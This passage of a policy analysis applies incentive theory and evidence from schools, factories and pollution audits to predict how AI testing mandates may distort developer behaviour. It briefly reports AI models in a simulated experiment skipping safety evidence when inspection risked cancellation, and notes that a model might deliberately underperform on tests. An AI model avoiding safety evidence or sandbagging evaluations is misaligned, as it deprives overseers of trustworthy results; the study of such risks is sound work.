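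Suitable legal minimums for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Each company would gain if the other invested more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so unless the law requires it.

The size of the effect depends on the assumed costs and on how much customers will pay for safety. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a minimum could not reduce it. The regulator in this model measures safety perfectly, so a better test would not stop the minimum from backfiring. The regulator would have to set a higher minimum or regulate the general developer as well.

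## What the three accounts predict for AI developers

Holmstrom and Milgrom, Goodhart, and Campbell would expect different side effects from a testing mandate. Official test results alone can't show which of these effects are occurring at AI companies.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

The most useful additional evidence would come from an outsider testing for the same hazard with new questions, with nothing depending on the result. If the developer has reduced the hazard, scores on both this test and the official one should improve. If the official score improves much more, the difference is score inflation.

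| Account | Prediction under a pass mark | Prediction under a trigger | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask model | The tested hazards diminish and untested safety work shrinks, without any deceit | The developer puts less effort into searching for dangerous capabilities and more into other work | The neglected work holds steady or grows when the stakes rise |
| Goodhart's law | Models cause more harm than earlier models with the same score | Models are more capable than earlier models with the same low score | The relation estimated before the mandate predicts harm or capability just as well afterwards |
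| Campbell's law, on the indicator | The official safety score rises more than the fresh one | The official capability score falls below the fresh one | The official and fresh scores move together |
| Campbell's law, on the work | Staff prepare for the test and get worse at finding and fixing real failures, even of the tested kind | Staff look for grounds to report a low result instead of looking for the capability | Staff find and fix as many failures outside the test as before |

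Some of these predictions overlap, and all of them can be true at once. Suppose a chatbot scores 80 on a test of how it handles dangerous requests and contributes to 30 serious incidents a year. Before the mandate, each additional point went with one fewer incident a year. If the score rises to 92 after the mandate, the old relation predicts 18 incidents a year.

| Situation | Official score | Fresh score | Incidents of the tested kind | Other incidents | Total |
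|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mandate | 80 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| After, without distortion | 92 | 92 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| After, with effort substitution | 92 | 92 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| After, with score inflation | 92 | 82 | 18 | 10 | 28 |

The old relation fails with either effort substitution or score inflation, so its failure would support Goodhart's law, but identifying which one caused it would require the fresh score. If staff also became worse at their work, incidents of the tested kind could rise above 20 while the official score improved. The mandate still does some good in both distorted cases because total incidents fall, though with more substitution the total could rise.

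A test can also lose its value without anyone responding to a mandate. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is bias, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the test. If B halves, the noise doubles. A question distinguishes best between models when its difficulty is close to the leading models' ability, so B falls as models improve and the questions become too easy. To test Goodhart's law, researchers would therefore need to compare the official test with a similar test of the same age that carries no legal duties. If both became equally uninformative, the mandate would not be needed to explain the decline.

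Bias can do harm even when the ranking of models stays the same. If every developer gains five points by practising for the test, the safest model still comes first, but models that would have scored 85 now reach a pass mark of 90. Researchers who checked only whether safer models scored higher would miss this.

The multitask prediction has a different weakness, which is that a defender could explain almost any result afterwards by saying that the tasks were complements. The prediction can be tested only if someone states in advance which untested work competes with the tested work for experts, computing time or the weeks before a launch.

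### A pass mark: China's 90 percent rule

Suppose a Chinese provider's chatbot gives acceptable answers 88 percent of the time and needs to reach 90. Its safety staff can work on the 31 listed risks, or on the long-term dangers that the 2024 document mentions but sets no questions for, such as self-replication and help with weapons. According to the multitask model, the provider would move staff to the listed risks. The chatbot's answers about those risks would really improve, but the provider would learn less about the long-term dangers.

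However, the two kinds of work may not compete. Training a model to refuse discriminatory requests might also make it better at refusing requests for malware. In that case, a stricter pass mark would reduce both dangers. This benefit seems less likely for self-replication, which depends more on what a model can do when it acts by itself than on which requests it answers.

Developers may also neglect a hazard that the test does cover. In their model of an AI system under evaluation, Wang and Huang find that the system puts too little effort into a tested dimension if the score gives that dimension too little weight. The 90 percent rule creates the same problem for a provider, because it counts every faulty answer equally. A risk with 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 would contribute about 10 questions to a random sample of 1,000, so a model that failed all of them would lose only about one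 percentage point.

Campbell's law predicts that reported rates will rise faster than the quality of the answers, particularly where the provider writes and grades its own test. Officials could check this by drawing their own questions. A gap between the reported rate and the rate on the official questions would be weak evidence on its own, since the official questions might be harder. The evidence would be stronger if the gap were widest among providers that had been just below the pass mark, because they gain most from a few extra points. A cluster of reported rates just above 90 percent would be ambiguous, since honest providers may also stop work once they have passed.

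### A trigger: a developer's own capability threshold

Suppose a developer has promised expensive safeguards if tests show that its model can give serious help with a biological weapon, and California law requires it to keep that promise. The developer then prefers a low score. It can get one by testing too weakly or narrowly to discover the capability, or by changing the signs that the test measures while leaving the capability largely intact.

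Even honest staff who carry out each test properly will report too many low results if they recheck every alarming result and accept every reassuring one. A low result is also weak evidence that a harmful capability is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule one out. This makes it difficult to tell whether a poor test reflects the developer's incentives or the state of the science.

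One test would compare the effort a developer puts into demonstrating skills it wants to advertise with the effort it puts into finding skills that would bring new duties. Another would give outside testers the same access and time as the developer. If they found no more than the developer did, that would count against the prediction. The distortion should be smaller where customers pay for the same skill. A developer that sells a model for its programming ability can hardly make the model look like a poor programmer, even if that ability also makes it better at hacking.

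Export controls on computer chips provide a historical parallel. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold them there as the A800 and H800. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, describes such chips as still useful for training advanced AI models. A year later, the department announced a ban on selling them to China. Nvidia had openly kept its chips below a legal threshold while preserving much of the capability the threshold was supposed to restrict.

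A developer that avoided a trigger might leave much less evidence. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), companies in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive not to document dangers unless the law requires records and outsiders examine them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) asserts that AI developers design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch. It also reports that only 9 percent of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for monitoring after release. This figure suggests that companies neglect later monitoring, but not that they choose tests to get low results.

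*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from an experiment with AI models as simulated decision-makers. The four models tested could inspect safety evidence before they acted, and all of them always did when inspection was free and created no obligations. The researchers then added a duty to fix any problem, with a possible delay or cancellation of the project. OpenAI's o3 then inspected the evidence in 40 percent of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in 90 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 still always did. When the researchers kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, the rates rose to 86 percent for o3 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

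The cost of inspection mattered more. With a cost and no duty, inspection rates fell to between 18 and 72 percent across the four models. Adding the duty then made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspect more often, the opposite of what a simple theory of avoidance predicts. Companies may behave quite differently from AI models, but the results give a regulator a reason to find out whether the threat of cancellation discourages testing more than a duty to repair does.

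### How far a developer resembles an employee

The multitask model describes an employer who pays an employee, whereas a regulator threatens developers with fines or exclusion from the market, much like the regulator with strict penalties in the model by Laufer and colleagues. The prediction of effort substitution still holds, because substitution depends only on how much better off the agent is with a good result. The prediction may even be stronger for a regulator. An employer who raises a bonus has to compensate the worker for the extra effort and risk, which gives the employer a reason not to raise it too far. A regulator can raise the stakes without compensating the developer. However, a developer can leave a small market, and the test then has little influence on that developer.

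A developer's staff have mixed motives. Some researchers would study dangers that the tests don't cover even without any reward, so the multitask prediction is strongest for companies that already do a lot of voluntary safety work. A new test may displace very little untested work if separate teams with protected budgets do the tested and untested work. Competition between the two for staff time may be sharpest soon after a mandate takes effect, because the company can hire more people over several years. Mixed motives also make outright deception harder, since some employees may object or tell outsiders.

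Markets, liability and reputation can reward work that the regulator does not test. Customers notice when a chatbot is unreliable or refuses harmless requests, and will pay for a better one. They have less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people. Liability could make the developer pay for more of that harm, much as a restaurant franchisee bears the loss if the business deteriorates. These incentives weaken the prediction that developers will neglect untested work when the test has a pass mark.

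Liability may have the opposite effect under a trigger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. A developer that fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to prevent accidents but also a reason not to look for problems. Disclosure rules reduce this conflict if outsiders can read the records and penalise a developer that did not look.

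Regulators' wish to report success, which Goodhart noted, strengthens all the predictions. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* adds that officials may come to treat a measure as an end in itself. From the early 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, defined by how many operations per second they could perform. It raised the threshold from 195 million in 1991 to 85 billion in 2000. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the government kept the measure until 2006. It responded much faster to Nvidia's modified chips, which shows that officials don't always keep a failing rule.

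### The remedies as rules for mandates

Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest remedy is a weaker incentive. In a mandate, a poor result could lead to a closer examination instead of a ban, or the decision could depend on several tests so that each one matters less. A weaker incentive also reduces work on the tested hazards, so it is a poor choice if the developer does almost no untested safety work anyway.

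Using more tests also costs money. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question hard enough to distinguish the leading models rises faster and faster as the models improve, because few experts can write one. Private test makers invest too little because they receive only part of a good test's value to the public. A company that received a fifth of this value would stop investing when another dollar would still bring the public five dollars in benefits. Governments would probably have to pay for some of the tests.

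The second remedy is to limit competing activities. A mandate could forbid developers to train on the regulator's questions, or to release a model while testing continues. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend such limits mainly for work that is hard to measure. They cite research on electronics firms by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, who found that firms more often used their own sales staff, instead of independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. One possible reason is that a firm can more easily stop its own staff from selling other companies' products.

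Such limits also prevent useful work. Practising on questions similar to the regulator's may be one of the quickest ways to make a model safer, and a delayed release deprives people of a product they may need. Officials would have to detect violations, which is difficult if they can't see what a company trains on.

Many proposals for AI testing would separate the testers from the builders. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a somewhat different separation, between work that is easy to measure and work that is hard to measure. A developer following their advice would make some staff responsible for untested dangers and pay them without regard to test scores. The case for independent testers is closer to Campbell's argument. In his Texarkana example, the contractors who taught the pupils had an interest in the pupils' scores. A mandate could require both kinds of separation, but the builders would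 still need to take care, because their everyday choices about data and training affect dangers that another team may not be able to fix later.

Independent testing also burdens developers and testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which examines evaluations by outsiders placed inside a company, lists the developer's staff time and its legal and reputational risks among the burdens. The evaluators may have to move staff from pre-release testing to these assessments, which is effort substitution among the testers. An assessment may offset some of the developer's burden if it produces evidence the developer needs for its reports under California's SB 53.

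To reduce the developer's risk, the paper proposes an exit clause, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. This would weaken the remedy, because developers with bad results would have the most reason to withdraw. Demand for evaluators may also outgrow supply. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

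### The dispute over oversight by measurement

Some critics think that better tests can't solve the problem. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that the companies and incentives that produce AI models also shape the tests, and that a model can adapt to a test during training without anyone working out how. In their view this makes measurement "inherently unstable", though not useless. They want every major evaluation framework to expire unless someone shows that it still works, and evaluators with different incentives to check one another.

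They also list signs that a test is failing, including sudden near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, leaked questions, and benchmark gains without matching gains in use. Near-perfect scores and shrinking differences would also appear if AI systems had simply improved, as Esposito and Zhang's model shows. Benchmark gains without matching gains in use are better evidence of distortion.

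The claim that all measures decay under "sufficient optimization pressure" is hard to refute, because if a measure holds up, anyone can say the pressure was insufficient. The argument about training is also stronger for some tests than for others. A model can adapt directly to a test if its developer trains it on that test or something similar, but much less directly if the regulator withholds the questions.

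*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural tests, identifies three separate pressures to use quick and simple ones: the race to release products, competition between countries, and the difficulty of more thorough testing. According to the paper, such tests are least adequate for finding objectives that a model conceals. If the paper is right, regulators might choose weak tests even where no developer had lobbied for them.

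*The Governance Misspecification Problem* is less pessimistic. It accepts that a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though the two sometimes conflict. It warns that rules go out of date. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5, so a fixed limit on training computation can miss increasingly capable models without anyone trying to evade it. The article recommends that laws state their purpose and that regulators review and update them quickly. It also notes that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

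*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) defends a role for tests under strict conditions. Developers would have to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims, and outside experts would review the justifications. For an existing model, a developer would have to show that it had considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model which failed the test tasks could not do the dangerous ones, and that testers had brought out the model's full abilities. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

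This would give developers subject to a trigger a reason to test thoroughly, because a low score from a weak test would no longer let them proceed. But the reviewers' approval would itself become a pass mark, and developers might learn to write persuasive justifications without learning much more about their models.

The conditions are also hard to meet. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about existing models when the danger is misuse by people. They see no clear way to do so when the danger is a model acting on its own, partly because such a model might deliberately perform badly on the test. Applied strictly, their rule could therefore halt the development of advanced models that pass every available test.

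*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes a less drastic response to the same uncertainty. Regulators and researchers would treat a capability score as a lower bound and leave a safety margin above it. The margin is hard to set in advance if the mandate itself changes how developers test. Suppose voluntary tests understate a capability by 5 points, but the error grows to 15 because developers test less thoroughly once a high score triggers duties. A margin based on the voluntary tests would then be 10 points too small.

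## Controlled experiments on multitask incentives

Researchers can measure an incentive's effect by giving it to some people at random and comparing them with the rest. If the groups are large enough, they should differ only in the incentive, so a clear difference in their later behaviour is probably its effect. To test the multitask model, researchers must also measure work that earned no reward. Two experiments with teachers, one in Kenya and one in India, did this and got different results.

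### Teacher prizes in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya with below-average results. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in 50 randomly chosen schools from this group. The prizes depended on the school's average score in the district exams for grades 4 to 8. Schools could win by scoring highest or by improving most, and 24 of the 50 did. Each winning teacher received goods such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21 to 43 percent of a typical monthly salary.

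The charity tried to prevent gaming. It counted only pupils who were enrolled when the programme began, so schools could not gain by recruiting stronger ones. It gave pupils who missed a multiple-choice exam a score of 15 out of 100, below the 25 or so expected from guessing, so teachers gained nothing by keeping weak pupils away. The charity also set its own exams, which did not affect the prizes. In the second year these were mostly fill-in-the-blank, whereas the district exams were nearly all multiple choice.

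By the second year, the score that decided the prizes was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools than in the others. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.) But about two-thirds of this difference came from pupils who would otherwise have missed the exams. Across the seven subjects, an absent pupil was counted as scoring about 13 points, while a pupil who sat the exams scored about 38. Seven more pupils in every 100 sat the exams, which added about 1.8 points to a school's average. Scores rose by about 1.7 points among the 59 percent of pupils who sat the exams, which added 1.0 point to the average. The dropout rate did not change.

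On the charity's own exams, pupils in the prize schools did no better than pupils in the other schools. The estimates are imprecise, though, so the gap between the effects on the two kinds of exam could be due to chance and is weak evidence of score inflation. Teachers' behaviour is stronger evidence. Headmasters in the prize schools reported more test preparation sessions, but teachers were absent as often as elsewhere, about 20 percent of the time. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils in the other schools.

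The answers to individual questions are consistent with this. On the charity's English exam, the prize schools had a larger advantage on the harder multiple-choice questions than on the fill-in-the-blank questions. Teachers in preparation sessions tell pupils to answer every multiple-choice question, which raises scores without improving the pupils' English.

However, nothing that Glewwe and colleagues measured got worse. The Kenyan teachers found easy ways to raise the score, as Campbell would have expected, but there is no sign that they withdrew effort from other work.

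### Teacher bonuses in India

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) describes an experiment in 300 rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, chosen at random, teachers earned a bonus if the whole school's scores in maths and language improved. In another 100, each teacher's bonus depended on their own pupils' improvement. The remaining 100 schools offered no bonus. A teacher earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of average improvement, after the first five points in the first year. The average bonus was about 3 percent of a year's salary.

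Because every pupil's improvement counted towards the average, teachers had no reason to concentrate on pupils near a pass mark. Outside teams ran the tests, checked pupils' identities and graded the papers centrally. About 30 percent of the questions were "conceptual", meaning they tested a skill in a form unlike the textbook exercises. Pupils also took tests in science and social studies, which teachers knew would earn them no bonus.

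The table shows the effects in both countries after two years, in standard deviations. The last column is the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Did it count towards the reward? | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya: prize formula, including absent pupils | Yes | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Kenya: district exams, pupils who sat them | Yes | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
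| Kenya: the charity's exams | No | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.11 |
| India: maths | Yes | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| India: language | Yes | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| India: science | No | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| India: social studies | No | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.28 |

The Indian gains in maths and language do not appear to come from drilling. Pupils in the bonus schools improved about as much on new questions as on repeated ones, and about as much on conceptual questions as on routine ones. As in Kenya, teachers were absent as often as before. But 64 percent of teachers in the bonus schools said they had made special preparations for the tests, against 32 percent elsewhere, usually by setting more work or giving practice tests. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found two cases of cheating in the second year and left them out of the results.

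The schools without a bonus also took the tests, received reports on their results and had visits from observers. Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared them with a further group that had none of this and found no difference in scores, which is discouraging for mandates that require a test but attach no consequence to it. Bonuses for teachers also had no effect on pupils' learning in two American experiments from the same period, in New York and Tennessee.

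### Why the two programmes differed

Part of the difference may be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the charity's exams in Kenya overlaps with those for science and social studies in India. The exams also measured different things, since the Kenyan ones tested the rewarded subjects in another format, while the Indian ones tested subjects that were not rewarded.

The type of reward explains some of the rest. In India, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years and school-wide bonuses by 0.15. The Kenyan prizes were also school-wide, and they raised district exam scores by almost the same amount, 0.14. The Kenyan incentive was probably weaker too. A prize was worth about as much as the average Indian bonus, which was about 36 percent of a month's salary, but only half the schools won one.

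The tests gave teachers different ways to raise scores. In Kenya, a teacher could raise the score by getting pupils to turn up and to guess, neither of which requires much teaching. In India, most questions were not multiple choice, and a missing pupil counted as having made no progress. By Baker's measure of distortion, the angle between what raised the score and what pupils needed to learn was smaller for the Indian test.

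Both sets of results come from the second year, so duration matters less than it might seem. However, the Kenyan programme was explicitly temporary, whereas Indian teachers heard that theirs would probably continue, which gave them more reason to build skills whose benefits would come later. In the year after the Kenyan prizes ended, the prize schools' lead on the formula almost disappeared. Their lead on the exams fell to 0.08, but Glewwe and colleagues could not tell whether pupils had kept or lost their gains.

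Another explanation from the multitask model is that unrewarded work suffers little if teachers were already doing little of it. Muralidharan and Sundararaman make this argument for India, where an earlier survey had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. But absence was nearly as common in Kenya. Low effort may therefore explain why neither programme visibly harmed unrewarded work, but it doesn't explain why only the Indian programme improved results that teachers weren't paid for.

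That improvement suggests complements, though perhaps not of the kind in the 1991 model. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that, among pupils who had made equal progress in maths and language, those in bonus schools did no better in science or social studies than those elsewhere. The overall gains probably arose because children who read better also learn more in other subjects. Teachers apparently did nothing extra for science, so the result does not show that one kind of teaching made the other easier for them. This comparison is less reliable than the main results because pupils' progress was not randomly assigned.

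For an AI test, the equivalent question is whether the tested skill is an ingredient of the untested ones, as reading is for science.

### Pay for quantity in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) is the most direct test of the 1991 model. It studied 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and satellite navigation devices at five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian. The firms recorded each worker's output. They inspected at most 5 percent of the products for quality and did not record who had made the faulty ones, so workers risked little by being careless.

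The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and knew who had made it. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Trials usually lasted three days. Nothing changed on the first day. Half the workers then received a letter offering a bonus for every item above an hourly target, while the rest received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The next day the groups swapped. The bonus came to about 40 percent of ordinary pay.

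Workers produced 16 percent more with the bonus than with the encouraging letter, and their defect rate rose by 72 percent. Hong and colleagues calculated the second figure from logarithms, but a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and zero has no logarithm. They therefore added a tiny amount to every record. The figure needs some caution because this can make the change from no defects to one look enormous. They report reaching the same conclusion with other amounts and with the plain defect rate. Without logarithms, the average defect rate rose from 1.2 to 1.6 percent, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

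Whether the bonus was worthwhile depends on how much harm a defect does. Suppose that each item can have only one defect and that a worker makes 1,000 items without the bonus, 12 of them faulty. With the bonus, the worker makes 1,162, of which about 19 are faulty. The firm gets 162 more items and about 7 more defects. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, it loses only if the harm from one defect exceeds the value of roughly 25 items. This is unlikely for a wall clock but quite possible for an AI model if the defect is that it helps someone with a weapon.

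The effects differed greatly between factories. In those that normally paid a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 percent and the defect rate by 97 percent. In those that already paid by the piece, output rose by only 4 percent and defects did not change significantly. In the published version of the study, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also find a significant loss of quality only among workers on a fixed wage.

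Hong and colleagues suggest that workers on piece rates were already close to their limit. These workers may also have given up some quality long before the experiment, since their ordinary pay rewarded quantity. The researchers did not assign the factories' pay schemes, so other differences between the factories could also have contributed. If this explanation is right, a legal reward for a score that customers already pay for would change little, because developers have already adjusted to it. A reward for a new score would affect both tested and untested work more.

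The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9 percent compared with the first day, without a significant increase in defects. Workers evidently had some effort in reserve, and they gave up quality only when they were paid extra for producing more.

### When someone can see the unrewarded work

Most earlier workplace experiments had not found this loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because employers in those experiments could see the quality even though they did not pay for it. Employees who expect to stay have a reason to protect work that their boss can see. In one of the same factories, Tanjim Hossain and John List had previously offered a bonus for quantity on tasks where managers could observe quality, and quality did not fall.

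An experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics* fits this explanation. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid some of the journal's reviewers to send in their reports before a deadline. The reports came in faster, and the quality of the recommendations to the editor, who knew the reviewers' names, did not change, but the reports for the papers' authors, who did not know the names, became slightly shorter.

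A regulator could therefore partly protect untested safety work by looking at it, even without scoring it. Reviewing records of what a developer investigated, or visiting occasionally, might be enough. The protection would depend on the developer caring what the regulator thinks, much as in the factories it depends on workers wanting to keep their jobs.

Personal judgement does not always cover more of an employee's work than an objective measure does, though. In *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Manthei and Sliwka (2018) studied a bank where branch managers had based bonuses on their own assessment of each employee. The bank then gave managers in some branches objective figures on individual performance. Manthei and Sliwka report that effort and profits rose. According to an earlier version of the study, *Multitasking and the Benefits of Objective Performance Measurement*,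 the gains came mainly from larger branches and from products outside the bank's core business.

In their model, this happens because a manager with many employees cannot follow everything they do. The manager looks mainly at the most profitable tasks, so employees neglect the others. Better figures can lead the manager to take the neglected tasks into account. In AI regulation, developers could similarly neglect their less prominent models if officials relied on a general impression of each developer and noticed only its most prominent ones. But the bank's aim is profit, and a product can earn the bank money without suiting the customer who buys it.

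### Auditors in Gujarat

In these experiments, someone with no stake in the result took the measurements the researchers relied on. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the incentives of the people who took the measurements. Certain industrial plants there must have their pollution audited every year, and they had always chosen and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared this system with a reformed one in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

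Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The researchers and the state regulator then changed the rules for two years at 233 plants picked at random from the 473. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

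Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. More honest reporting also led the plants to cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on high readings once it could believe the reports.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the plants received all of them together. A mandate that copied only one, such as central payment, might achieve less. This matters in Illinois, where the law requires an independent auditor but lets the developer hire one. Auditors may also be harder to check in AI, because two competent teams may reach different conclusions about what a model can do, whereas a technician who returns to a chimney with the same instrument can expect a similar reading.

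### Short trials and rare failures

People need time to learn how to exploit a measure. In Kenya, the effect on scores under the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second. Until the first award ceremony, some teachers had not realised that absent pupils reduced their chance of a prize. A trial of three days, or even two years, may therefore understate the gaming that a permanent rule would produce. It may also understate the benefits, since a permanent reward could attract better teachers or justify investments that take years to produce results.

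The agents were also individuals or small groups. The factory workers worked alone, and a typical Kenyan school had 12 teachers, who could easily see whether a colleague had turned up. In an AI company, one team may train a model while another tests it and executives decide when to release it. A mandate would affect each team mainly through what executives choose to reward, and none of these experiments had such a chain of command.

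Rare disasters are the hardest outcome to study with controlled experiments. Suppose one developer in 1,000 causes a disaster in an ordinary year, and a badly designed mandate doubles that risk. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, an experiment would need to observe about 23,500 developers with the mandate and as many without it for a year. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Researchers would have to count something more common, such as near misses, and would then need to know whether the mandate had changed how often companies report them.

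## Records of schools and hospitals under targets

When a rule covers a whole school system or health service for years, people have time to learn how to exploit it, and researchers can use official records to see what they did. But the rule was not assigned at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, usually from earlier trends, similar places without the rule, or people who had little reason to change because of it.

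### Score inflation and untested subjects in Chicago

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a national multiple-choice test, mainly to tell parents and teachers how children were progressing. The city then began requiring pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 to reach minimum reading and maths scores on the test to move up a grade. It also put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils read at or above the national norm, and it could dismiss or reassign the staff of a school that did not improve. In the 1996–97 school year, 71 elementary schools went on probation.

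The economist Brian Jacob followed individual pupils' scores through the change. His *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (2005) found that maths and reading scores rose sharply compared with both Chicago's earlier trend and other large midwestern cities. According to his Education Next article, *High Stakes in Chicago*, maths scores by 2000 were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than expected from earlier trends and the changing mix of pupils, and reading scores were about 0.2 higher. The maths gain was about a quarter of the usual difference between one grade and the next. Scores in cities such as Cincinnati, Milwaukee and St. Louis, which had no similar policy, followed the same trend as Chicago's until 1996 and then stayed roughly flat, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation.

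Chicago's pupils also took a state exam with no direct consequences. Jacob found that the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on it, which suggests score inflation. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the state exam put more weight on problem-solving and some of its reading questions had several correct answers. Once the Iowa test mattered, pupils may also have tried harder on it and less hard on the state exam. In that case, even identical tests would have given different results.

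After the policy began, the share of correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts questions and 6.8 on computation questions, but by only 4.3 on problem-solving questions. The Iowa test gave heavy weight to number concepts and computation, which are probably also easier to teach, so maths teachers seem to have concentrated on what would raise the score most. Guessing explains only a little of the gain, because although more pupils finished the test, pupils also got a larger share of their answers right.

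Jacob objects to dismissing gains on one test because they do not carry over to another. A child who has learned to add fractions has learned something useful, even if a second test has few questions about fractions. Similarly, an AI developer that trained its model for a regulator's questions about malware might reduce the danger from malware without making the model safer in general. The gain would be inflated only if people took the score as evidence of general safety.

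Scores were also inflated outside Chicago. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob compared scores on state tests with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes test that the federal government gives to samples of pupils. He found considerable inflation in several states, including some with very different testing systems. This supports Campbell's law as it applies to the indicator. It also supports Goodhart's law, because gains on state tests no longer came with the expected gains on the national test.

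But some gains carried over to other tests. The No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law of 2002, required every state to test pupils each year and to intervene in schools that did not improve enough. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared states that already had such a system with states for which it was new. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores on the national assessment by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, but not their reading scores. Schools gained nothing from high scores on that assessment, so drilling for it is unlikely to explain the rise.

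Jacob also found that Chicago's teachers shifted effort away from science and social studies, which did not count towards promotion or probation. The multitask model predicts this substitution of effort. But pupils in the Indian experiment improved in the same two unrewarded subjects. Different stakes may partly explain this, since the Indian teachers could gain only a small bonus, while a teacher in a Chicago school on probation could lose their job.

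### Pupils who did not count

A school can also raise its average by leaving weak pupils out of it. If 100 pupils average 50 points and the school excludes ten who average 30, the average rises to 52.2 even though no pupil has learned more. In Chicago, many pupils in special education were exempt from the promotion rule, and the district left some of their scores out of its official results. Jacob found that special education placements increased after the policy began. Schools also held some pupils back before they reached a grade in which the new standard applied.

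Selection of this kind makes school records harder to interpret. Each year about 10 percent of Chicago's pupils did not take the test, and the district left out the scores of another 10 to 15 percent. Jacob repeated his analysis with everyone who took the test and got similar results, but he could not include pupils who had no score. He also calculated that the extra special education placements could explain only a small fraction of the gains.

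AI developers may have a similar opportunity. The transparency reports under California's SB 53 cover only new or substantially modified models, so a developer with some influence over what counts as a substantial modification can partly determine which versions are reported.

### Attention to pupils near the pass mark

No Child Left Behind judged schools by how many pupils reached a "proficient" score. A teacher could improve the school's result by helping a child from just below that score to just above it, but usually not by helping a child who was far below it or already well above it. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, looked for the effect of this incentive among fifth-graders in Chicago. They compared pupils who took the Illinois state test in 2002, when the law first attached consequences to it, with pupils who had similar third-grade scores but took the test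 a year earlier.

Pupils in the middle of the range gained noticeably in reading and maths, the weakest pupils did not gain, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The same pattern had appeared after Chicago's 1996 reform. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded from these results, and related ones for sixth-graders, that the level of the pass mark determines how teachers divide their time between stronger and weaker pupils.

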